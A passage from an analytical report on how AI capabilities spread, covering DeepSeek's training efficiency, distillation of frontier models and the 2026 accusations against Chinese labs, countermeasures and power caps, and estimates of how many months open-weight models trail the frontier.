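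Even the smaller of those two models took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, though, and finding good methods takes more compute because many of those tested fail. Heim and Huang note that DeepSeek ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. They suggest that learning to use fewer chips may require starting with many more. A follower with less compute can copy the results but would struggle to repeat the research.

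Running the models at scale is demanding too. DeepSeek's recommended setup for V3 uses at least 320 chips just to generate output, which the company admitted could be a burden for small teams.

### What leaders gained

The largest developers could read the same papers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had noticed V3 a month before R1 made it famous, and he praised how V3 handled stored context and used mixture-of-experts.

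It is hard to tell whether American companies copied DeepSeek's methods. The blog insufferable.dev claims that Anthropic and OpenAI adopted its techniques for shrinking stored context, and cites their prices as proof. Anthropic cut its price for rereading a million stored tokens from $0.50 to $0.20 between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI cut its price from $0.50 to $0.10 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Copying could explain these cuts, but so could newer chips, independent discoveries or stronger competition. OpenAI also cut its price for ordinary input by 60% at the same time, so much of its cut for stored tokens was not specific to stored context.

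The evidence is better for ideas moving the other way, from other developers to DeepSeek. For V4, DeepSeek adopted Muon, an optimiser that other researchers developed, and it credits OpenAI with two of the techniques it used, one of which helped keep training stable. DeepSeek publishes its methods, but it can evidently still learn from companies that publish less.

DeepSeek has also used its own savings much as a leader would, to train with more compute. By the six-operations rule, V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. DeepSeek gives no chip-hours in its account of V4's training setup, so outsiders can't repeat the cost comparison they made for V3. On chips like those at Colossus 2, a run of this size would need about 4 megawatts for 90 days. Many companies could manage that, but Heim and Huang worried about what would happen if someone applied the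 same methods to a far larger cluster. They were glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.

Richer developers can also get more out of the published weights when electricity is scarce. NVIDIA reports that its GB200 systems run V4-Pro with 30 times the performance per watt of the older H200, at a similar speed for each user. The company has an interest in selling new chips, and the advantage may be smaller in other conditions. But if the figure is roughly right, a developer that can afford the newer hardware could serve far more users than one with the same model and power supply but older chips.

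## Distillation from frontier models as a channel of diffusion

Anyone can download and use DeepSeek's published weights, but most frontier models stay on their developers' servers. A follower can still collect such a model's answers and train its own model on them. The model that produces the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

A follower that distills a leader's model needs less compute than the leader did, even if nobody has found a better training method. Some American officials and companies think this copying, rather than efficiency, is the main reason Chinese developers stay close to the frontier. Experiments show that distillation can pass on particular skills very cheaply to a student model that is already capable, but there is much weaker evidence that it determines how fast followers progress.

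### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model sees one correct next token at each position in a text. In the original form of distillation, the student sees the probability that the teacher gives to every possible token, which is far more informative. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss for one token as

L = −τ² Σₐ σₐ(z_T/τ) log σₐ(z_S/τ).

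Here z_T and z_S are the teacher's and student's raw scores for the tokens, and σₐ converts them into a probability for token a. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. The temperature τ sets how much weight unlikely tokens get. If the teacher gives "chocolate" 70%, "music" 20% and "rain" 10% after "I really like", these become 52%, 28% and 20% at τ = 2, so the student learns more about the second and third choices. The factor τ² keeps the strength of the training signal roughly constant when τ changes. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

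An outsider usually can't do this with a commercial model, because the company doesn't reveal the necessary information. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models, makes this point in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* on Interconnects. The outsider sees only the model's text, and trains the student to predict that text as if a person had written it. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, are especially useful because the student can learn the intermediate steps. OpenAI hides its models' traces by default, and Lambert thinks Google probably began hiding Gemini's for fear of distillation.

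In on-policy distillation, the student model attempts a task, the teacher model gives its probabilities for each token of the attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This gives the student practice at recovering from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get when it learns only from the teacher's text. But the method generally requires the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a developer that owns the teacher or can download it.

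### Small models that learned from R1

The best-documented success is DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. About half were mathematics problems and a quarter were programming tasks. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each and kept only the correct ones. It then fine-tuned six open-weight models on this set, without reinforcement learning. The six models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

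The table gives the percentage of problems that some of these models solved on the first attempt. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
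| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics by a wide margin but lost to it on science and programming. The 32-billion-parameter student came fairly close to R1 on all three tests.

The comparison between the two 32-billion-parameter models matters most for followers. DeepSeek trained one of them with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model generated 512 answers at each step, or over five million in total, but still did much worse than the one trained on 800,000 of R1's answers. DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models of its own, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. A developer with only enough compute for a small model could therefore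 use a teacher model to reach performance it couldn't easily have reached by itself.

### Why imitation works better than it did in 2023

Earlier experiments were much less encouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general problem-solving, these models did no better than the original models, and sometimes did worse. Their answers had ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but often got the facts wrong.

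Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more conversations didn't. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should focus on better base models. However, when they trained a model on 6,000 synthetic examples of one kind of question, about facts in Wikipedia, it improved greatly and approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that task.

R1's students had much better base models than the imitation models of 2023 and a training set nearly 30 times larger, with worked solutions that DeepSeek had checked for correctness. They also learned methods, such as how to solve equations, which transfer to new problems in a way that isolated facts don't. Otherwise the two results largely agree. R1's students gained most in mathematics, the subject of half their training examples, so DeepSeek's approach resembles the narrow imitation that already worked in 2023, applied to a very valuable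 skill.

### When a teacher saves compute

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured when distillation is better than ordinary pretraining. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, using the teachers' full probabilities. With N for parameters, D for tokens, and S and T for student and teacher, the compute is roughly

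6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T.

The compute behind a distilled model goes to training the teacher, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the student. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter teacher was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a 7-billion-parameter student learns from it on 100 billion tokens. Training the student takes 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. Training the teacher took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 32 times as much as the other two combined.

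If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, distillation always works less well than spending the same compute on training the student directly. It saves compute only when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and even then only until the student has enough data or compute for ordinary training to catch up. A follower saves compute because a leader has already trained the teacher, which takes the largest share of the compute, whereas a better algorithm would save compute for everyone.

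A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, because beyond some point the student can no longer imitate it well. This effect is known as the capacity gap. Lambert describes something similar in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected.

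### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on capabilities that American laboratories had developed (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs for distillation (The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). The same month, Google reported an attack that involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

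Anthropic published more detailed figures on 23 February. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
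| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, use of tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So collecting data adds very little to a follower's lag, at least for a company with a system already in place. Most of the lag must come from training and otherwise building the follower's own model.

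The White House and the State Department made similar accusations in April. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy and says it greatly reduced their costs and development times. It also says the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation.

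Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Collins reports in *‘Extraction and distillation’* that, after the earlier accusations, the embassy said Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

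### Checking the advisory

The advisory gives few numbers. It says the six companies extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", and that Z.AI alone took billions from GPT-5.5. R1's training set for smaller models had 4.3 billion tokens, so quantities like these could matter for the later stages of training. But they are far smaller than the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of the companies' strategies. To show this, they would have to compare what distillation contributed with the contribution of each company's own pretraining, reinforcement learning and research.

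Some of the dates don't fit either. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 "to train their R1 and V3 models". V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 teachers came out after that:

- Claude 3.7 in February 2025
- previews of two Gemini 2.5 models in the spring
- Claude Sonnet 4 in May
- Grok 4 in July
- GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August
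- Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September

The last three or four of these models also fall outside the period that the agencies themselves give, depending on where "mid-2025" ends.

One innocent explanation is that the agencies are using "R1" and "V3" for all versions of the two models, which DeepSeek kept updating during 2025. DeepSeek could well have trained the later versions on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the advisory also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and of the teachers on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a smaller related model existed when DeepSeek trained it.

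The entries for other companies have similar problems. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, as a teacher for MiniMax's M2, which came out in October. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models for Moonshot, but these include one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana, as well as gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had published for anyone to download and use. Anthropic's separate figures make it likely that the campaigns happened, but these problems make the lists poor evidence of which teacher contributed to which student.

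A more important disagreement concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. Moonshot's training records could settle this, but they aren't public.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that V3's base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from those models indirectly, without DeepSeek intending it. This kind of copying doesn't require access to a company's service, and it will grow as people post more AI-written text online.

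### What a billion tokens buys

How much distillation saves depends partly on the price of the frontier model's output. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150–400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange. At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, that many tokens would cost $3.75–10 million. This price overstates the average for long exchanges, because input tokens cost less.

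| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One billion tokens from a frontier model | $25,000 |
| 4.3 billion tokens, the size of R1's training set for smaller models | $110,000 |
| Training R1 and its predecessor R1-Zero from V3's base model | $280,000 |
| 150–400 billion tokens, Lambert's estimate | $4–10 million |
| A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on rented H100s | $190 million |

A billion teacher tokens cost less than 1/7,000 as much as the large training run. Training on them is also cheap. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's training set would take about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or a few thousand dollars of rented H100 time.

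But the student still needs a strong base model, which takes a large training run. The tokens replace only part of post-training, and that part was cheap anyway in early 2025. Buying 4.3 billion tokens from a frontier developer would have cost over a third of what DeepSeek spent on compute for R1 and R1-Zero. A follower that already had V3's base model would have saved perhaps $170,000 by buying them.

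It would probably have saved more on things the table leaves out. DeepSeek's figure covers only the successful training, not the failed experiments before it. Human experts who write out solutions are expensive too. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that American companies distil from people, through data suppliers that earn billions of dollars, while Chinese companies distil from American models because it is cheaper and less trouble. Teacher models can also supply the training tasks. Anthropic says that some requests aimed to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, and Lambert thinks good tasks are often the hardest thing to get. These savings grow as leaders spend more on post-training.

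### Does copying set the lag?

Just Security concludes from the February disclosures that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Anthropic goes further and says that these companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities they took from American models. On this view, followers stay close because leaders keep giving them something to copy, and the lag is the time copying takes. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, gives this view some support. It questions whether developers with little compute find new methods faster than those with a lot, since the transformer came from Google and reasoning models from OpenAI, and it says followers therefore have to rely more on replicating others' work.

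If this view is right, MIRI's catch-up rates partly reflect compute the leaders had already used rather than better methods, because a student model's training compute doesn't include its teacher's.

However, there are good reasons to doubt that copying accounts for most of the diffusion. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of reasoning from a teacher model, and its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because V3 might have seen some reasoning traces on the web, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on a mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The resulting seven-billion-parameter model scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Developers can evidently train models to reason without a teacher, although the second result is much less impressive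 than the first.

The Zyphra researcher considers distilled data a useful head start that developers could do without, arguing that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on a model's own answers. A developer without a teacher model could start by having its model attempt each problem many times and training it on the best attempts, though this would waste some compute. Building varied tasks and checking answers reliably are harder problems, and distilled data doesn't solve them. The researcher isn't neutral, because Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, but R1-Zero supports the argument.

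Lambert calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude negligible, and considers the other two companies' data substantial but not crucial to their post-training. "Negligible" may be too strong. Teaching small models to reason took 800,000 examples, but teaching one narrow task in 2023 took only 6,000, and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected on its own service. Even so, DeepSeek has the most famous efficiency gains of the three companies and used Claude by far the least, which counts against the claim that copying explains those gains.

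The gap between the catch-up rate of about tenfold a year and the frontier rate of sixfold roughly limits how much time distillation can save a follower. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would wait 2.6 years at the frontier rate and about seven months less at the catch-up rate. Those seven months include every advantage of going second, of which copying outputs is only one. Both rates are uncertain, but on these figures distillation leaves most of the wait in place.

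### What a teacher can't supply

A teacher has to be able to do something before a student can copy it. A follower that relied entirely on distillation would always have to wait for the leader, and would learn nothing from a model the leader kept private. Students can still surpass their teachers, but the extra ability has to come from their own training. Busbridge and colleagues saw students outperform their teachers in some of their experiments, and Lambert gives the example of Claude Sonnet, which for a time outperformed the larger Claude Opus that he believes helped train it.

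That training takes compute, and in reinforcement learning most of the compute goes into generating the student's own attempts at tasks. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute because they don't show what the student tends to get wrong. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, the share of a model's ability that comes from copied text should shrink, and Lambert thinks this is already happening. He expects distillation to remain most useful when a follower enters a field where it is far behind, such as research-level physics, and needs some first examples.

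Officials also expect copies to be worse than they look. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that foreign companies were building on "fragile foundations" (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*). His memo says that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The 2023 experiments make this plausible, but it weakens the claim that distillation is how these companies keep up, because if the copies are much worse than they appear, copying has closed less of the gap.

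### Countermeasures

To limit distillation, companies can look for unusual patterns of use, check customers' identities more carefully, share warnings with one another and reveal less of a model's reasoning. Anthropic says it is doing the first three and is also developing ways to make outputs less useful for training. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers get. The Next Web objects that companies would be giving worse answers to people on mere suspicion, and that innocent customers would have no way to find out.

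A leader could also stop selling access to its best model and offer only finished products, or use the model only internally. Either would cost it revenue. Lambert doubts that any leading company will give up selling direct access and thinks that fully preventing distillation is almost impossible. He expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect. Anthropic also supports export controls, on the grounds that a company needs advanced chips to distil at scale.

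Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that if the countermeasures worked, they would cause a temporary setback and hurt independent companies most, because large ones such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. The Zyphra researcher adds that China has enough experts to write its own training data.

Open-weight models make the channel even harder to close. Once one follower has published a good model, others can legally learn from it without using the leader's service, and they can use its full output probabilities. A leader that blocks all distillation of its own model can therefore delay the first copy but can't control further distillation from that copy. American companies can also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, used text from Moonshot's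 Kimi K2.5 for the first stage of fine-tuning its model Inkling.

### Distillation under a power cap

A power cap on followers would make distillation more attractive to them, because the leader's chips and electricity produce the answers they buy. Lambert thinks Chinese companies already distil partly because they have more money than they can spend on chips, and buying a model's outputs is one of the few ways to turn that money into something like extra compute.

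Generating the teacher's output for distillation takes little compute. If the teacher uses 200 billion parameters for each token, which is a guess, 400 billion tokens take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.16% of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The electricity would therefore matter little to a leader under a power cap. The leader might still raise prices or restrict access because it had less compute for all its customers. A tenfold price rise would bring the cost of 4.3 billion tokens to about $1.1 million, which most serious followers could afford. Restricting access to the best models would hinder them much more.

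A cap could also delay copying by slowing the leader down. In the earlier example, the leader's compute quadruples every year, the follower's doubles, and the follower reaches a new capability after 4.4 years whether or not a cap freezes the leader's compute. That calculation leaves out distillation. Suppose the leader sells access as soon as it has the capability, and copying then cuts the compute the follower needs by a fixed factor. The leader reaches the capability after 2.0 years without a cap and 3.5 years with one.

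| Saving from copying | Years until follower has the capability, no cap | Years, leader's compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 3-fold | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10-fold | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 100-fold | 2.6 | 3.5 |

If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by tenfold or less, delaying the leader doesn't delay the follower, because the leader still reaches a new capability before the follower has enough compute to distill it. If the reduction is 100-fold, capping the leader delays the follower by almost a year. People who believe distillation is the core of Chinese AI development should therefore expect a power cap on American companies to slow the spread of new capabilities to China too. If distillation is only a useful head start, as the experiments and costs suggest, a cap on the leader would narrow its lead without delaying anyone behind it.

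## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The lag of open-weight models shows how soon anyone with enough hardware can run capabilities that first appeared at the leading companies. Most broad estimates for 2026 fall between two and eight months. The lag has not clearly shrunk over the years, and it depends on a handful of companies that could stop publishing their model weights.

### Measuring the lag

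The lag is usually measured as the time between the day a closed model first reached a given score and the day a model that scores as high had its weights made public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind at release |
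|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, with 337 points against 368 for the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, had 323.

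The lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If a new open-weight leader came out every four months, each two months behind on its release day, the lag would climb from two months to six before each release and average four. Lags measured on release days are therefore lower than averages over time.

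The result also depends on what counts as matching. Raschka looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open model, so the open model may score well below it. R1's 130-day lag starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) counts from the same day until an open model scores higher than o1-preview. On its benchmarks, that didn't happen until May 2025, when DeepSeek updated R1, so the lag is 8.5 months instead of four.

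In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the closed models just below and just above it. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives harder benchmarks more weight in separating strong models.

These are all backward-looking lags. A forward-looking lag, the time followers will need to reach today's frontier, has to be forecast. In July, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its April 2026 launch, or 8.6 months after if Moonshot kept to its own faster trend. They may have needed only seven months, since K3.1 Pro beats Claude Fable 5 on Raschka's index and scaling01 rates Fable 5 about level with Mythos Preview. However, the two rankings come from different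 indexes.

### Estimates from four to eight months

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They tested significance by recalculating the models' index scores many times from random samples of the benchmark scores. They counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, a generous rule. When they instead required its main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months. Their earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

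Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the gap between open-weight models and the frontier at 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The report's estimate is nevertheless close to Epoch AI's.

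The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro when the model came out in April and judged it similar to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI puts models and tasks on a common scale, much as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

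In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer open-weight model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it. Two evaluations of different models are too few to show that the lag was shrinking.

### Why one series halves and another doesn't

Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis report that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI. They divide the history of language models into three eras, use different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open models took to overtake an early leading closed model. The table also gives the average time between releases at the closed frontier and the ratio of the two times.

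| Era | Closed model | Open model that overtook it | Catch-up time | Days between frontier releases | Catch-up time in releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1, May 2025 update | 8.5 months | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 | 2.9 |

(The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.)

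The number of months open models take to catch up with the frontier has halved. Frontier developers also release models faster now, so the lag has stayed between two and three frontier releases in every era.

The trend is also fragile because it rests on only three observations, and other reasonable choices of models break it. GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks for the third era, and open models took six months to overtake it. In the first era, DeepSeek-V3 almost matched GPT-4o after seven months, less than the 8.5 months of the next era. Llama 3.1 405B also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by ten points, so an untested open model may have overtaken GPT-3.5 Turbo earlier.

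Raschka's series doesn't halve because he compares each open model with whichever closed model it matches at release. This put Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind, although open models had taken 17 months to overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI was then mostly making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, so a follower could come close to a frontier that was barely moving. Seven weeks after Llama's release, o1-preview began a new era and the gap widened again. A series that restarts its count in each era measures how fast followers close such gaps, whereas Raschka's also depends on when in the cycle a model is released.

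The choice of benchmarks can also produce a decline in the lag. In mid-2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and projected that it would reach zero around 3 December. When he repeated the analysis for 18 benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other benchmarks it had grown moderately. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Index, according to scaling01, so progress in coding strongly affects it.

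*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index in October. But on 3 December, the day of the predicted crossing, Raschka found that K3.1 Pro was three months behind on the Progress Index.

According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the lag would disappear in about 11 months. I wouldn't put much weight on this projection, because the last one like it turned out to be wrong.

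### Weaker results on new and long tasks

Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a four-month lag may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Their developers probably tune them more aggressively for the public ones.

CAISI's evaluation put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, but on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its own list of benchmarks before it saw any results. The table compares V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on one public benchmark and two that developers can't easily train for.

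| Benchmark | Task | Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | Fixing reported software bugs | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 63% | 46% |

GLM-5.2 followed the same pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

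Long tasks are another weakness of open-weight models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested their hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulations than short tasks.

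Overall, AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured for most of 2025. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026, based on Epoch AI's cyber index. Closed models had made unusually large advances in hacking in April, and AISI had warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match them.

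Open models also trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning from photos of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and V4-Pro scored 41% on a test of finding several details in a million-token text. On professional work, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time.

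Open-weight models thus trail the frontier by an average of roughly four to six months on familiar tasks of moderate length. I would add a few months for unfamiliar or very long tasks.

### Models that developers haven't released

Every estimate so far counts from the day a closed model became public, but the company had the model earlier, sometimes much earlier. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They calculate that if Mythos Preview finished training in mid-February 2026, Anthropic waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5.

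Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5, but if Mythos Preview was at least as capable, Ergo was 289 days behind what Anthropic had already built. Open developers also hold models back, though sometimes only briefly. Moonshot AI offered K3.1 Pro through its own service in late October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. How long it had the model before late October isn't public.

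Open-weight models' lag behind public models is the better guide to how long other people wait for an open-weight model that matches one a company already sells. It understates the leading companies' research lead, because they can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

### How much capability a month contains

The faster the frontier moves, the more capability a given lag represents. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A four-month lag equals 4.7 points at the first rate and 2 at the second. In 2026, Epoch AI directly measured a larger gap of 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This gap is closer to what its stricter six-month lag implies.

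Task length gives a more concrete picture. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every d months, a lag of L months means that they can handle tasks

2^(L/d)

times as long. With Mozilla's figures, L = 4.4 and d = 5.5, the ratio is 1.74. When the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open one can do tasks of about 7 hours. If progress sped up so that the length doubled every three months, the same 4.4-month lag would give a ratio of 2.8, and the open model would manage little more than 4 hours.

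Mowshowitz estimates in *On Kimi K3* that the model is at least four and probably six months behind the frontier. He writes that this is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

A power cap that slowed the frontier would instead narrow the gap. If the doubling time for task length rose to 11 months, a 4.4-month lag would give closed models only a 1.3-fold advantage. But a cap that also limited followers would probably lengthen the lag, as the earlier catch-up calculations show, and cancel some of the narrowing.

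### Who makes the leading open models

The final training runs behind open-weight models are small by frontier standards. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, with those for the two closed models marked as speculative.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
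| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

CAISI judged V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, so DeepSeek apparently matched an eight-month-old model with a seventh of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 18-fold per year, close to MIRI's median for catching up. This estimate rests on a single pair of models, and the compute figure for GPT-5 could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

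At the rental price used earlier, the four open runs would have cost about $8 million to $18 million each. Many universities and medium-sized companies could raise that much, yet none of them is among the leaders. That amount would pay only for the final run, not the research behind it.

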